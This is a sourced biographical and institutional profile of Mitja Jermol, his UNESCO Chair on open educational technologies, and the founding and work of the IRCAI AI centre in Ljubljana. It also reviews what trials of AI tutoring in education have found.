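# Mitja Jermol on open education, IRCAI and UNESCO's work on AI governance

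## Jermol's career, his posts and the UNESCO terms behind them

Mitja Jermol is a research manager at Slovenia's national research institute, the Jožef Stefan Institute in Ljubljana. He holds a UNESCO Chair on open technologies for education and is deputy head of the International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence (IRCAI), which works from the same institute under the auspices of UNESCO. In these posts he speaks about AI in education, unequal access to AI, its use for sustainable development, and the part international bodies should play in governing it.

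He came to these questions from educational technology and running projects, not from law, philosophy or machine-learning theory, and this background is much of what makes his views interesting. The research plan of his Chair, in the Jožef Stefan Institute's *Research*, starts with the practical complaint that companies have marketed digital tools to schools for decades, yet schools adopt them slowly because the tools don't match what teachers and pupils need. Someone who starts from that problem will probably want different things from AI policy than someone who starts from the dangers of powerful models.

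### From mechanical engineering to IRCAI

Jermol graduated from the Faculty of Mechanical Engineering at the University of Ljubljana in 1992 and took his master's degree there in 1996. According to an older Jožef Stefan Institute staff biography, *Mitja Jermol*, his research covered cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in systems), computer-aided design and manufacturing, and artificial intelligence. In 1996 he became head of research and development in the educational publishing division of DZS, a large Slovenian publisher. His department worked on digital publishing, multimedia, knowledge management and the use of computers in teaching.

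He joined the Jožef Stefan Institute in January 2003 and came to lead its Centre for Knowledge Transfer in Information Technologies, which works on e-learning and on publicising research results. He also runs VideoLectures.NET, the centre's library of recorded academic lectures. He spent much of his time on European Union research projects. A biography in IRCAI's *AI and Circular Economy* lists 15 under the EU's sixth and seventh research programmes, while Frankfurter Buchmesse's *Mitja Jermol*, a 2026 speaker's profile, gives a total of more than 30 that includes later programmes. Only some of these projects concerned education; others dealt with transport, smart cities and factories. He also co-founded two companies, Quintelligence and Cycorp RER, and the research plan for his Chair later included Quintelligence's software for modelling users.

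The Chair dates from 30 September 2014, when UNESCO's Director-General, Irina Bokova, and the director of the Jožef Stefan Institute, Jadran Lenarčič, signed the agreement in Paris. In the institute's announcement, *New UNESCO Chair on Open Technologies for Open Educational Resources*, Jermol traced the institute's work on open education back to 2001 and described "a national initiative to set the country in the direction of open learning". The announcement calls him "Dr", but the Slovenian research database lists a master's as his highest degree.

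IRCAI came later, with an agreement between Slovenia and UNESCO that took effect on 1 October 2020 (IRCAI, 2020). The speaker's note for Jermol's lecture *Opening Education with Artificial Intelligence* gives his title at IRCAI as chief project officer, in charge of projects that apply AI to global development problems. IRCAI's staff list, *Team*, now places him second, after John Shawe-Taylor. On its own pages, IRCAI calls his post both "deputy head" and "deputy director".

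His published work is modest in size and belongs to engineering. In August 2026 the national research database's page for the centre, COBISS's *Mednarodni raziskovalni center za umetno inteligenco*, listed 74 publications for him, 126 for Shawe-Taylor and 117 for their colleague Tanja Zdolšek Draksler. In November 2025 his personal entry, COBISS's *MSc Mitja Jermol*, showed only ten items in Scopus, an international index of academic work, with 116 citations in total. His h-index for the last ten years was 5, meaning that five of his works had at least five citations each. Citation counts are a poor measure of someone who builds platforms and runs programmes. His registered fields are control systems and intelligent software, with no entry for education or public policy, so a reader who wants his views on governance has to look mainly outside the academic literature, in speeches, interviews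 and the projects themselves.

### What UNESCO's name does and does not confer

Both of Jermol's titles include the name of a United Nations agency, and readers can easily infer more from them than the underlying documents support.

*The UNITWIN/UNESCO Chairs Programme* (UNESCO, 2022), the rulebook for the scheme, defines a UNESCO Chair as a team at a university or research institute that works with UNESCO on a project of common interest. The head of the host institution signs an agreement with UNESCO's Director-General. The host proposes and appoints the chairholder, and UNESCO approves any new one. The appointment need not involve a new job. UNESCO gives the Chairs no regular funding, so the host has to find the money, although a Chair can apply for a grant through its country's national commission for UNESCO. The scheme covers about 900 institutions in more than 120 countries.

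The host institution gets a contact among UNESCO's specialists, invitations to UNESCO events, and the use of a special logo while the agreement lasts. It needs written permission to use UNESCO's own logo. Only the host institution, not the Chair, can issue diplomas or award prizes. Agreements initially run for four years, and UNESCO can decline to renew one if the team has not done what it promised or if its plans no longer fit UNESCO's priorities. The agreement is with the institution, so Jermol could not take the Chair with him to another employer.

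IRCAI is a Category 2 centre, which means that a member state sets it up and pays for it, and it works under UNESCO's auspices. UNESCO's general strategy for such centres describes them as "legally outside the Organization" (UNESCO, 2016). Gaining this status is a political process as well as a technical one. According to UNESCO's *Establishment in Slovenia, of an International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence (IRCAI)* (2019), a government proposes a centre, UNESCO sends a mission to test the proposal's feasibility, the Executive Board makes a recommendation, and the General Conference of all member states decides.

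The terms for IRCAI itself are public because Slovenia had to ratify them. The country's official gazette, Uradni list, published them in the *Zakon o ratifikaciji Sporazuma med Vlado Republike Slovenije in Organizacijo Združenih narodov* (2020). The Slovenian government must provide all the resources the centre needs, including premises and administrative staff, and it provides the operating money through an arrangement with the Jožef Stefan Institute. UNESCO may lend experts or staff but does not have to, and it accepts no legal responsibility for anything the centre does.

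A governing board approves IRCAI's programmes and its yearly work plan. The Slovenian government, UNESCO's Director-General, the Slovenian National Commission for UNESCO, the Jožef Stefan Institute and two Slovenian universities each have one representative on the board. Up to three other member states may also join. Slovenian bodies therefore hold five of at most nine seats, and UNESCO's Director-General holds one.

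In return, IRCAI may put "under the auspices of UNESCO" after its name and use the UNESCO logo on its documents and web pages, on conditions that UNESCO sets. UNESCO's power over the centre comes from being able to withdraw this permission. It can evaluate the centre at any time, and either side can end the agreement with 30 days' notice. The original term was six years, with an evaluation, paid for by Slovenia or the centre, before any renewal. IRCAI has passed that evaluation. At its anniversary event in May 2026, the institute's director, Leon Cizelj, spoke of an eight-year extension, IRCAI (2026) reported. The programme, IRCAI's *UNESCO Chair celebration and launch* (2026), scheduled Jermol to present the evaluation and renewal.

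Neither the UNESCO Chair nor IRCAI has the power to make rules. A Chair is based on a cooperation agreement with a single institution. IRCAI's objectives are research, training, public information, "open solutions" for development and policy support to governments that ask for it, with special attention to gender bias and to AI in Africa. It can draft, advise and convene, but governments and parliaments make the law, and UNESCO's General Conference adopts its standards. Jermol can therefore have influence only by persuading people who have those powers or by building things that others use. The opinions he gives as chairholder or as deputy head of IRCAI are not UNESCO's.

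### Open educational resources and the two Recommendations

All this work is tied to the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), 17 goals that the UN's member states adopted in 2015 and aim to meet by 2030. They range from ending poverty to protecting the oceans. SDG 4 is quality education for everyone, at every age. IRCAI's founding agreement names eight of the goals, including education, gender equality, reduced inequality and climate action.

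Open educational resources (OER) are one way to pursue SDG 4. UNESCO's *Recommendation on Open Educational Resources (OER)* (2019) defines them as teaching, learning and research materials, in any format, in the public domain or under an open licence. The licence must let others obtain the material at no cost, reuse it, adapt it and pass it on, so material that is free to read online but cannot legally be copied does not qualify.

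The text of that Recommendation is itself an example. UNESCO (2022) published it under a Creative Commons licence, so anyone can copy or rework it without the permission that ordinary copyright would require, provided they credit UNESCO and release their own version on the same terms. *The OER Recommendation (by language)*, an online book, presents the six official language versions as separate chapters and adds a tool for commenting on the text.

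An open licence can make a physics lecture in Slovene free to use, but it doesn't help a teacher in Ghana who cannot find or follow the lecture. This is why the title of Jermol's Chair includes "open technologies", meaning software that finds, translates, adapts and recommends open materials. The Chair's research plan lists a system for recording lectures, tools for analysing content across languages and a recommendation engine. The plan also includes collecting large amounts of data on how students learn and using them to suggest improvements.

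The 2019 Recommendation asks governments to act in five areas: training people to make and use OER, adopting policies that favour it, widening access, finding ways to pay for it, and cooperating across borders. It says states should encourage open licences for publicly funded teaching materials and count creating OER as professional or academic merit. They should also offer printed or offline versions where learners need them and support materials in local languages, particularly endangered indigenous ones. The cost of essential materials should not fall on individual teachers or students. The Recommendation mentions AI mainly as a tool for automatically processing and translating OER, which is close to what Jermol's Chair had set out to do five years earlier.

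His team says it contributed to the text. The Chair held a planning meeting at UNESCO headquarters in February 2016 on the concept note for the draft, according to the Jožef Stefan Institute's *News Archives*. In May 2019, the institute wrote on the Chair's news page that Jermol and his team had been working "ceaselessly" on it. The preamble builds on an action plan agreed in Ljubljana in 2017, which supports a Slovenian connection, but it does not mention the Chair. Only Jermol's own institute has vouched for how much he contributed to the wording.

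The second text, UNESCO's *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), is broader. UNESCO's member states adopted it on 23 November 2021, the date on its cover. UNESCO New Zealand's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence Recommendation* explains that the text is founded on human rights and dignity, with principles such as transparency, fairness and human oversight of AI systems. Its "policy action areas" turn the principles into tasks for governments in fields such as data handling. A legal summary by the American Society of International Law (ASIL) adds that the text addresses everyone involved in the life of an AI system. It asks them to promote human rights, diversity and the health of the environment, and to set up data protection and governance mechanisms.

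Neither Recommendation is binding, unlike a UNESCO convention, which binds the states that ratify it. Much of the OER Recommendation lists measures that states "are encouraged to consider", and each state is to act within its own constitutional practice. Its firmest requirement is that governments report to UNESCO every four years on what they have done about OER. The AI Recommendation rejects the use of AI for social scoring and mass surveillance, but states apply it on a "voluntary" basis. *UNESCO Member States Adopt Recommended Ethics for AI* (2021), by the news agency IPS, pointed out that some of UNESCO's 193 members are known to use AI for such surveillance.

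### What can count as evidence of his views

Jermol has expressed his opinions publicly in press statements, interviews and lectures and, less directly, through the projects he has chosen to run. These sources differ in what they can prove about his views.

Jermol's press statements as deputy director show what he is willing to support publicly on IRCAI's behalf. According to IRCAI's summary, he said at the anniversary in May 2026 that the centre was entering a mature phase and would now aim for measurable impact in education, sustainable development and responsible digital change. Someone in his post could hardly have said anything else on that occasion, and the wording is that of his employer's press office. Such a statement is good evidence of how IRCAI wants ministers and UNESCO to see it, but weak evidence of what Jermol would argue if he were free to disagree. Positions that IRCAI publishes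 without naming him are IRCAI's.

An interview or lecture is a better guide to Jermol's own thinking, because he has to give reasons. In the abstract of his lecture on opening education with AI, he observes that cities, factories, shops and armies already use AI successfully, while education has adopted very little of it. He then sketches a learning environment that would follow and support each student and teacher individually. The abstract shows what he thinks the problem is and what he hopes for, but not whether the tools work. He was also presenting his own institute's software, which gave him every reason to be hopeful.

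Jermol's projects show what he thought worth years of work and other people's money, and that is harder to fake than a phrase in a speech. But he shares the credit with partners, grant conditions shape the design, and a programme's existence doesn't prove that anyone learned from it. Still, a project's design can reveal a preference that his speeches leave out. Open Education for a Better World, the mentoring programme that his institute runs with the University of Nova Gorica, had 82 people building open courses and other materials in 2020, according to the Jožef Stefan Institute's *UNESCO Chair on OER*. Although the Chair is devoted to AI and other open technologies, it relied on 73 human mentors to guide the participants.

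## Official records and press statements on IRCAI and Slovenia's role

IRCAI grew out of Slovenia's work with UNESCO on open education, the field of Jermol's Chair. Official accounts agree on this but differ on who first suggested an AI centre.

### From the open education congress to the launch

In September 2017 Slovenia hosted the second World Open Educational Resources Congress. According to the Slovenian government's *Signing of the agreement to establish an International AI Research Centre*, the congress's success raised the country's standing, and in 2018 the education ministry proposed the centre to UNESCO. UNESCO's management replied favourably that November and asked for a detailed proposal. The proposal the ministry then sent placed the centre inside the Jožef Stefan Institute for an "initial phase".

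Jermol gave a different account in *International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence in Ljubljana*, a Slovenian government article from December 2020. He dated the idea to 2000 and said he had been one of "four enthusiasts" who wanted an international centre that would bring researchers to Slovenia instead of losing them abroad. He said UNESCO proposed the centre to Slovenia, apparently in 2016, because the two had worked well together on open educational resources. Both accounts can be true, since UNESCO's rules leave the formal proposal to a government, and someone at UNESCO may have suggested the idea before anyone in Ljubljana drafted an application. The official paper, UNESCO (2019), starts from Slovenia's proposal, but it would have done so whoever first suggested the centre.

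UNESCO carried out its feasibility mission in January 2019, and the General Conference unanimously approved the centre in the last week of November. The Slovenian government's *UNESCO-backed AI research centre to be built in Slovenia* dates the decision to a Monday, which was the 25th, but the government's later account gives the 26th.

The education minister, Jernej Pikalo, and UNESCO's Assistant Director-General for Communication and Information, Moez Chakchouk, signed the agreement on 5 March 2020. The text in Uradni list gives the place as Paris, so The Slovenia Times' *Artificial intelligence research centre kicking into action* is probably wrong to name Ljubljana. Parliament ratified the agreement on 9 July. The vote was 81 to 0, according to The Slovenia's *UNESCO opens Artificial Intelligence center in Ljubljana*. The agreement took effect on 1 October, the day the government received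 UNESCO's notice that the formalities were complete, according to IRCAI (2020).

IRCAI had been working for months before the agreement was in force. It announced a chair for its policy committee in May and ran an international consultation for UNESCO in July.

The public launch followed on 29 and 30 March 2021. The Slovenian government's *The launch event of IRCAI* reports more than 1,000 registered participants from over 50 countries. Slovenia's president, Borut Pahor, spoke, and UNESCO's Director-General, Audrey Azoulay, joined from Paris. She said that none of UNESCO's many other centres yet dealt with AI. John Shawe-Taylor, the director, presented the centre's history and early results. A panel on building a global AI community included several speakers from African countries, in keeping with the founding agreement's emphasis on Africa.

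IRCAI was the first UNESCO Category 2 centre for AI. A centre for AI research and ethics in Riyadh gained the same status in November 2023, according to Arab News' *UNESCO grants Saudi AI center Category 2 status* (2023).

### What Jermol told the press in 2020

Jermol met the press on 10 March 2020, five days after the signing. Photographs in STA's *Artificial intelligence research centre kicking into action* show that Marko Grobelnik, an AI researcher at the same institute, also spoke. According to the Slovenian government's *Hosting UNESCO's Artificial Intelligence Centre the greatest achievement of Slovenian science*, Jermol said that UNESCO had approached Slovenia because it recognised the country's potential in AI. He said "this is not only about technology" and that the centre would study AI in its wider social setting and how AI could help solve global problems.

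The Slovenia Times adds that Jermol spoke of interest from foreign companies. He thought the centre could speed up development considerably and that Slovenian companies would benefit too.

Nine months later he said more about the centre, calling it "a highway to the global world" and a huge achievement for Slovenia. He wanted it to combine Slovenian and foreign knowledge to work on global problems. He again said that it would go beyond technology, this time naming the social sciences. The repetition suggests that this point mattered to him, though it was also a convenient way to distinguish a small new centre from much richer AI laboratories.

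In the December article, Gašper Hrastelj of the ministry's UNESCO office gave two reasons for UNESCO's choice. The first was Slovenia's record in AI, with research going back to the early 1970s, about 200 researchers and ten companies developing the technology. Those figures are respectable for a country of two million people, but many larger countries could have offered more. The second was Slovenia's long partnership with UNESCO, especially on open education, which probably did more to set it apart. If so, the work on teaching materials that Jermol's Chair represented was a large part of the case for putting an AI centre in Ljubljana.

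All these statements come from people celebrating a success. Pikalo told reporters that Slovenians were "the pioneers in the story of artificial intelligence". Jermol made more specific claims than his minister, including a forecast that readers can check against later events.

### The forecast of independence

Jermol said in March 2020 that the Jožef Stefan Institute would host IRCAI at first and that the centre would operate independently after about two years. IRCAI is still at the institute.

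When IRCAI announced European Union funding for a project called RAIDO in 2023, it described itself as operating "within the AI department", and the phrase is still in IRCAI's *News*. Its senior staff, including Shawe-Taylor and Jermol, use the institute's email addresses. IRCAI reported that at the anniversary in May 2026 the institute's director, Leon Cizelj, said he was proud that IRCAI was an important part of the institute's research environment. Either of the first two details alone would be weak evidence that IRCAI is part of the institute, since an independent centre could rent an office there and use its email system. Cizelj's remark is stronger evidence because he runs the institute.

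It is less clear whether the centre is a legal entity in its own right. The agreement obliges Slovenia to give it "functional autonomy" and the legal capacity to make contracts, go to court and own property. The Slovenia Times expected it to become a legal person shortly after the signing, but neither IRCAI's account of the anniversary nor the institute's page about the centre mentions a separate legal entity. The centre is legally separate from UNESCO, but that does not establish whether it has its own legal personality.

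Jermol's forecast also did not fit well with the agreement the minister had just signed. Its title places the centre "at the Jožef Stefan Institute", and none of its articles provides for a move. The people setting up IRCAI wanted it to be independent, but Slovenia broke no promise to UNESCO by leaving it at the institute.

### Whether Jermol is a co-founder

Jermol is not formally a co-founder of IRCAI, although this history could suggest that he is. The Jožef Stefan Institute's *International Research Centre on Artificial Intelligence under the Auspices of UNESCO* names the Government of Slovenia as the founder and Shawe-Taylor as the head, and the government used the same description at the launch.

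There is a case for informally calling Jermol a co-founder of IRCAI, but then several others would be co-founders too. The Slovenian government called him "one of the key players" in developing and setting up the centre, and by May 2020 he was a member of its management. Grobelnik held the same position, and the government's article uses the word "founder" for Hrastelj, the ministry official. Jermol himself spoke of four people without naming the others, and he dated their idea to three years before he joined the institute.

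Mitja Jermol was one of the people who set up IRCAI. His 2026 speaker's profile from Frankfurter Buchmesse lists him as its deputy director, but uses "co-founder" for other ventures connected with the institute.

### Mission, money and output

In 2020, IRCAI said its main aim was to provide "a focal point, a funding pathway, and an accelerator" for work towards the Sustainable Development Goals. It said its experts already covered education, assistive technology, waste, climate change and the circular economy. Early in the pandemic, its researchers built an online service called Coronavirus Watch.

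The two research themes that Jermol described in 2020 have since become six "pillars". The recordings in *IRCAI 6-Year Celebration* (2026) cover an AI academy, science and development, international engagement and policy, entrepreneurship, digital platforms, and outreach. Mihajela Črnko, who is responsible for international relations, presented the policy pillar. Jermol chairs the programme committee on the circular economy. Although he is a senior manager of the centre, its policy work does not seem to be his area.

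Official descriptions of IRCAI's funding differ slightly. The agreement makes Slovenia responsible for all of it, but in 2020 IRCAI described itself as "partially directly funded" by the state, and The Slovenia Times reported that it would have to raise some of its money itself. Some of that money comes from grants for projects such as RAIDO, which aims to develop trustworthy AI that uses less energy. IRCAI's headline put the RAIDO grant at 9 million, but projects of this type usually have many partners, so IRCAI's share was probably much smaller.

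The director must submit annual reports to the governing board, including a self-assessment every two years, and the board examines independent audits. IRCAI does not appear to publish any of these reports or audits. Outsiders can therefore see much of what the centre does, but not its costs or how many full-time staff it has.

IRCAI lists about 20 research projects on its website. In February 2026 it hosted an AI olympiad in Ljubljana for 102 school students from 26 countries. It also runs an academic journal and publishes the Global Top 100, its list of AI projects. Some of its work supports governments on policy, as its founding agreement describes. IRCAI's experts helped the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for digital technologies, prepare a profile of Georgia's digital economy. In 2026 IRCAI supported a training school in Jamaica for Caribbean leaders working on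 AI governance. These examples show IRCAI's activity, but not whether governments follow its advice.

### The policy committee and the ethics Recommendation

IRCAI's first public step into policy was to appoint Mark Minevich chair of its AI policy committee in May 2020. Minevich, who was president of the consultancy Going Global Ventures and an adviser to Boston Consulting Group, issued the announcement himself. In IRCAI's *International Research Centre for AI Under the Auspices of UNESCO Appoints Artificial* (2020), Jermol welcomed Minevich's "strong business perspective" and said that one of the centre's main activities would be work on policies and regulations "that are properly addressing various aspects of AI".

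So Jermol favoured international rules of some kind, but he did not say which rules or who should enforce them, and "properly" is vague enough for people with very different views on AI regulation to accept. The choice of Minevich is a little more informative. Grobelnik praised him for bringing hundreds of government and business decision-makers together at seminars. In 2020 IRCAI's managers seem to have seen policy work largely as giving advice and making introductions, with companies involved from the start.

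From 27 to 29 July 2020, IRCAI ran an online regional consultation on UNESCO's planned Recommendation on the Ethics of AI. Seventy-four experts from 25 countries took part and made proposals for the text. UNESCO then asked IRCAI to analyse the results of all the regional consultations. This analysis was arguably more influential than the consultation IRCAI ran, because whoever summarises hundreds of comments affects which of them the drafters notice.

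At the launch, Azoulay confirmed IRCAI's role by thanking its team for leading the consultation. The claim about IRCAI's role is therefore better supported than the one about Jermol's role in the earlier Recommendation on open educational resources. However, she thanked the whole team, and how much of the work Jermol did is unknown.

After UNESCO's member states adopted the Recommendation in 2021, UNESCO asked IRCAI to support an expert group on putting it into practice. IRCAI's *AI and Ethics* describes the centre's own ethics working group, with the philosopher Vanessa Nurock. The group is to advise on ethical questions, help educate policymakers and the public, and oversee all of IRCAI's projects and partnerships so that the centre avoids "ethics washing" (using ethical language as decoration). This is a sensible safeguard for a centre that works with large companies, but IRCAI gives no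 example of a project that the group has changed or stopped.

In 2026, IRCAI responded to the international debate on AI safety with a research agenda called "ethical by design", reusing its phrase for building ethical principles into a system from the start. The agenda is an institutional position, and Jermol's name does not appear in the announcement's headline.

### The Global Forums on the Ethics of AI

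UNESCO's Global Forum on the Ethics of AI brings governments, companies and researchers together to discuss how to apply the Recommendation. Slovenia hosted it at Brdo pri Kranju, north of Ljubljana, in February 2024. More than 600 people from almost 70 countries attended, according to the Slovenian government's *Slovenia hosts the Global Forum on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. Eight organisations, including Microsoft, Mastercard, Lenovo and Salesforce, signed an agreement with UNESCO to develop AI in line with its recommendations.

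The Ministry of Digital Transformation organised the forum under UNESCO's patronage, and Azoulay co-chaired it. The minister, Emilija Stojmenova Duh, argued there for global cooperation. The Slovenian government's *Prime Minister Robert Golob meets with UNESCO Director-General Audrey Azoulay* (2024) reported that the discussions had concentrated on security and regulation. The government's account of the forum itself mentions neither IRCAI nor Jermol. Both contributed to Slovenia's reputation in AI ethics, but by 2024 the government could hold an event of this size through a ministry.

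IRCAI's role is more visible at the next forum, held in Bangkok from 24 to 27 June 2025. UNESCO and its partners invited research papers, and IRCAI published the call and the results. One track covered law, public policy, ethics and the social sciences, with themes that followed the Recommendation's policy areas, such as the environment, culture and gender. The organisers offered to subsidise travel, without which researchers from poorer countries might be unable to attend.

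IRCAI's *Global Forum on the Ethics of AI (GFEAI) 2025* describes the selection of 36 papers, 12 of which won awards. One of the three joint first prizes went to Nancy Kwangwa, a librarian at the Women's University in Africa, for a study of a training programme that taught students and staff to use generative AI responsibly. Another went to a paper on Egypt's mix of binding law and voluntary codes. At least four of the 12 papers concerned education, a subject close to Jermol's interests, although he wrote none of them. A paper on Brazil's AI observatory shared third prize, and João Pita Costa, a senior researcher at IRCAI, was one of its seven authors. UNESCO published the proceedings in January 2026.

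An institution with no power to make rules can realistically take part in governance by issuing calls for papers and awarding prizes. A call for papers lets it choose which questions are discussed, and a prize can bring a librarian's work to the attention of ministers. This does not mean that any government changed a policy afterwards.

IRCAI also took part in the AI Action Summit, the meeting of governments and companies in Paris in February 2025. It titled its report on the event "Shaping the future of AI Governance". This is a generous description of attending a very large summit, and the title alone does not show that IRCAI affected the outcome.

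### Slovenia in GPAI, the OECD and AI diplomacy

Slovenia also works on AI policy outside UNESCO. It was a founding member of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), which governments set up in June 2020 and later combined with the OECD's AI work. When it announced the signing of the IRCAI agreement, the Slovenian government called Slovenia "extremely active" on AI in the OECD, the Council of Europe and the European Union. It also said that a Slovenian expert, whom it did not name, had joined the team drafting UNESCO's Recommendation on AI ethics.

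Grobelnik is the person in Ljubljana most closely connected with GPAI and the OECD, and he has represented Slovenia in both. He was also the country's "Digital Champion" at the European Commission in 2020, and he works on research and strategy at IRCAI. Jermol's press statements of March, May and December 2020 deal with IRCAI and UNESCO and do not mention GPAI or the OECD, though the first two came before GPAI existed. The two men seem to have divided the work according to their backgrounds, with Jermol closer to UNESCO and education.

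IRCAI has also become useful to Slovenian diplomacy. During Slovenia's presidency of the Council of the EU in 2021, the foreign ministry and IRCAI organised 14 events on AI with Slovenian embassies and missions in 12 countries. In April 2026, IRCAI took part in a UNESCO consultation on the United Nations' Global Dialogue on AI Governance. An education minister signed the centre's founding agreement in 2020. At the anniversary six years later, the foreign minister, Tanja Fajon, praised the centre as proof that Slovenia could contribute to AI governance and "science diplomacy".

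## Interviews and lectures on AI, education and inequality

Jermol's lectures and interviews deal mostly with learners and teachers and barely mention the diplomacy around IRCAI. In 2020 and 2021 he spoke mainly to people who build or study open education, and talked about what software could do for them. By 2025 he had begun to add warnings, and was also speaking to schoolteachers and pupils.

### An education fitted to each learner

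In 2020 UNESCO set up the OER Dynamic Coalition, a network to help countries carry out the 2019 Recommendation on open educational resources. UNESCO had planned to launch it at its headquarters but moved the event online on 2 March because of Covid-19, according to *Launch of the UNESCO Dynamic Coalition for Open Education Resources (OER)* (2020). Jermol recorded a video talk for the launch. According to the Jožef Stefan Institute's summary, he discussed four aims. These match all the Recommendation's areas of action except international cooperation, which is the coalition's own job. The talk is weak evidence of Jermol's own opinions because he was explaining a policy governments had already agreed on.

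AI was more prominent that summer. Jermol gave a presentation at the coalition's consultations of 22 to 24 July, where the first session was titled "OER Powered by AI", according to OER Africa's list of slides. According to Digital Watch's *High-level dialogue*, he presented his Chair's work on the same idea at a discussion of how to apply the Recommendation during the pandemic.

In his lecture for eMadrid, a network of Madrid universities that studies educational technology, Jermol described his hope of making education "open, global, personalized, inspiring, un-obstructive, accessible to everyone". The lecture is undated, but he already had his post at IRCAI, so he gave it in 2020 or later. He promised to show working software from his institute, including programs that calculate what a student can do and plan what to teach next. The last item on his list was "a global learning general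 AI", which the abstract does not explain. During Open Education Week 2021, he gave a one-hour online talk with almost the same title for North-West University in South Africa, according to NWU's *Opening up Education with Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

The fullest account of how this would work is in Jermol's 2021 Slovene slides, *Umetna inteligenca in prihodnost vseživljenjskega učenja* ("Artificial intelligence and the future of lifelong learning"), on the website of the Slovenian Institute for Adult Education. He started from what he called a mechanistic system, modelled on Frederick Taylor's methods for running factories. He wanted to replace mass, uniform teaching, in which someone delivers content, with individual and multilingual learning based on exchange between people.

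He then listed what makes learning hard for adults. Some obstacles are practical, such as overwork, poor digital skills and certificates that employers may not value. Many are emotional, such as fear of failing, lack of confidence and feeling isolated when studying alone. Teachers also communicate with adult learners too rarely.

Jermol proposed an "intelligent assistant", software that would first collect open materials from across the web, clean them and analyse them in different languages. It would model each learner, identify their existing skills and compare these with a goal such as a new job. From this it would generate a sequence of materials, check progress and award micro-credentials, certificates for small units of learning. In his diagram, the teacher at the end of the process could be a "human/machine".

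The case for automation rests partly on scale. Jermol estimated that there were more than 80 million teachers and over two billion open educational resources, far too many to search by hand. The resource count probably includes openly licensed photographs and other works not made for teaching, but even a much smaller number would be too many to search that way.

The learner model is less convincing. One slide lists the data it could use: site visits, device type, minutes spent and the page on which a person left. Such data can show that someone left a statistics course after ten minutes, but not whether they were confused, bored or interrupted. An automatic learning path could help someone who lacks the background for a course, but it is harder to see how it would help with the isolation on Jermol's list.

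### What trials of AI tutoring have found

In February 2025 Jermol told the Italian newspaper Italia Oggi that AI in education needs "experimentation, testing and validation in real teaching and learning contexts", according to IRCAI's English text of the interview. Researchers have since published such trials, and the results support part of what he hoped for.

In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (PNAS, 2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues report a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. In each of four mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised it, and then they took an exam without help. During practice, one group had only its books and notes, and another had a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had a version that the researchers had supplied with the correct solutions and teachers' advice and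 instructed to give hints but not the answer.

During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48% higher than those with only books, and pupils with the hint-giving tutor scored 127% higher. In the exam, though, pupils who had practised with the ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than the group with only books, while the tutor's pupils did about as well as that group. Many pupils with the ordinary chatbot had asked it for the answers. The experiment used GPT-4 in 2023. Today's models make far fewer mistakes in school mathematics, but pupils can still copy answers from them.

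A World Bank trial in Nigeria had more encouraging results. In *From Chalkboards to Chatbots*, Martín De Simone and colleagues (2025) studied a six-week after-school programme in which secondary pupils practised English with Microsoft's Copilot while teachers guided them. Participants improved in English by 0.23 standard deviations compared with pupils who had missed out on a place in a lottery, a large gain for so short a programme. However, the pupils who missed out had no extra lessons, so some of the gain may have come from extra time with a teacher.

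The Nigerian result matters for Jermol's argument because it comes from public schools in a country where good teaching is scarce, which is where he hopes AI and open materials will do most good. But the pupils who already had better marks gained most, so a tool that is "accessible to everyone" can raise everyone's results and still leave weaker pupils further behind their classmates. Both trials were also short, and neither tested anything like the assistant of 2021, which was meant to guide people through years of study and work.

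The trials best support a modest version of his claim, that AI can help pupils practise if it is designed to make them think and a teacher stays involved. In Turkey, even pupils who used the well-designed tutor did no better in exams than pupils who used books.

### Critical thinking and the "victims" of AI

Jermol gave the Italia Oggi interview after speaking at the Next Gen AI Summit in Milan. Italy's education ministry held the summit from 31 January to 3 February 2025 for more than 1,500 pupils and teachers (Ministero dell'Istruzione e del Merito, 2025). The interviewer, Alessandra Ricciardi, suggested that schools must teach young people how not to become victims of AI. Jermol agreed and said that the scientific method matters more in a world "where everything can be manipulated". He advised pupils to "question everything" and take part in the debate.

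He did not say what being a victim of AI would involve. A pupil might believe a fake video, or might learn nothing by relying on a chatbot instead of thinking, and these problems need different remedies.

*Lateral Reading on the Open Internet* (Sam Wineburg and colleagues, 2022) describes a study of 499 American high-school students. In six 50-minute lessons, teachers showed some of the classes how professional fact-checkers quickly leave an unfamiliar website and look up who is behind it. Those students became better at judging sources than students in ordinary classes. The study supports Jermol's belief that schools can teach this kind of judgement. It also suggests that pupils need to learn particular habits as well as the general advice to "question everything", because someone who stares suspiciously at a well-made fake may never find the flaw.

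The Turkish experiment shows how hard the other problem is. Pupils who had used the ordinary chatbot did not think they had learned less, although their exam results had fallen. Even a pupil who doubts every fact a chatbot gives can fail to notice this loss. The hint-giving tutor prevented most of the harm without any lesson in critical thinking, so whoever designs or buys the software is partly responsible.

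On 26 February 2025, Jermol and Matjaž Kljun, a researcher at the University of Primorska, spoke to teachers in Trieste at the invitation of the France Prešeren science secondary school. According to HICUP Lab's *Mitja Jermol (IJS) and Matjaž Kljun (UP) in Trieste about AI* (2025), they described AI as a tool based on advanced statistics. They recommended teaching children computational thinking, which means breaking a problem into steps that a computer could carry out, to help them understand what AI can do and where it fails. Jermol probably shares these views, but the wording may be Kljun's, because the lab's summary does not separate the two speakers' remarks.

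Some teachers have turned the idea into lessons. In October 2025 Jermol was one of five jurors for a teaching competition at ASEFClassNet18, a conference in Maribor, Slovenia, for teachers from Asia and Europe. IRCAI's *Teachers Explore Ethical AI Through Innovative Teaching Projects at ASEFClassNet18 Conference* (2025) describes the winners. In one project, pupils in Australia, the Philippines and Bulgaria used AI tools to analyse social and environmental issues and then judged the output. In another, pupils looked for bias in AI's answers about energy. These lessons are much closer to the scientific method than a general warning is, because the pupils have a claim to check.

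ASEF reported that 83% of participating teachers strongly agreed in the organisers' survey that they had developed critical thinking about AI's role in education. The pupils in Turkey also felt that they had learned well, so a survey of this kind cannot replace a test of whether the lessons work.

### "People will"

IRCAI opens its report on the Maribor conference with Jermol's best-known line from 2025: "AI will not transform education, people will." He gave a keynote there, but IRCAI does not say whether the line comes from it. The line seems very different from the 2021 description of AI as an assistant and from the idea that a machine might take the teacher's place.

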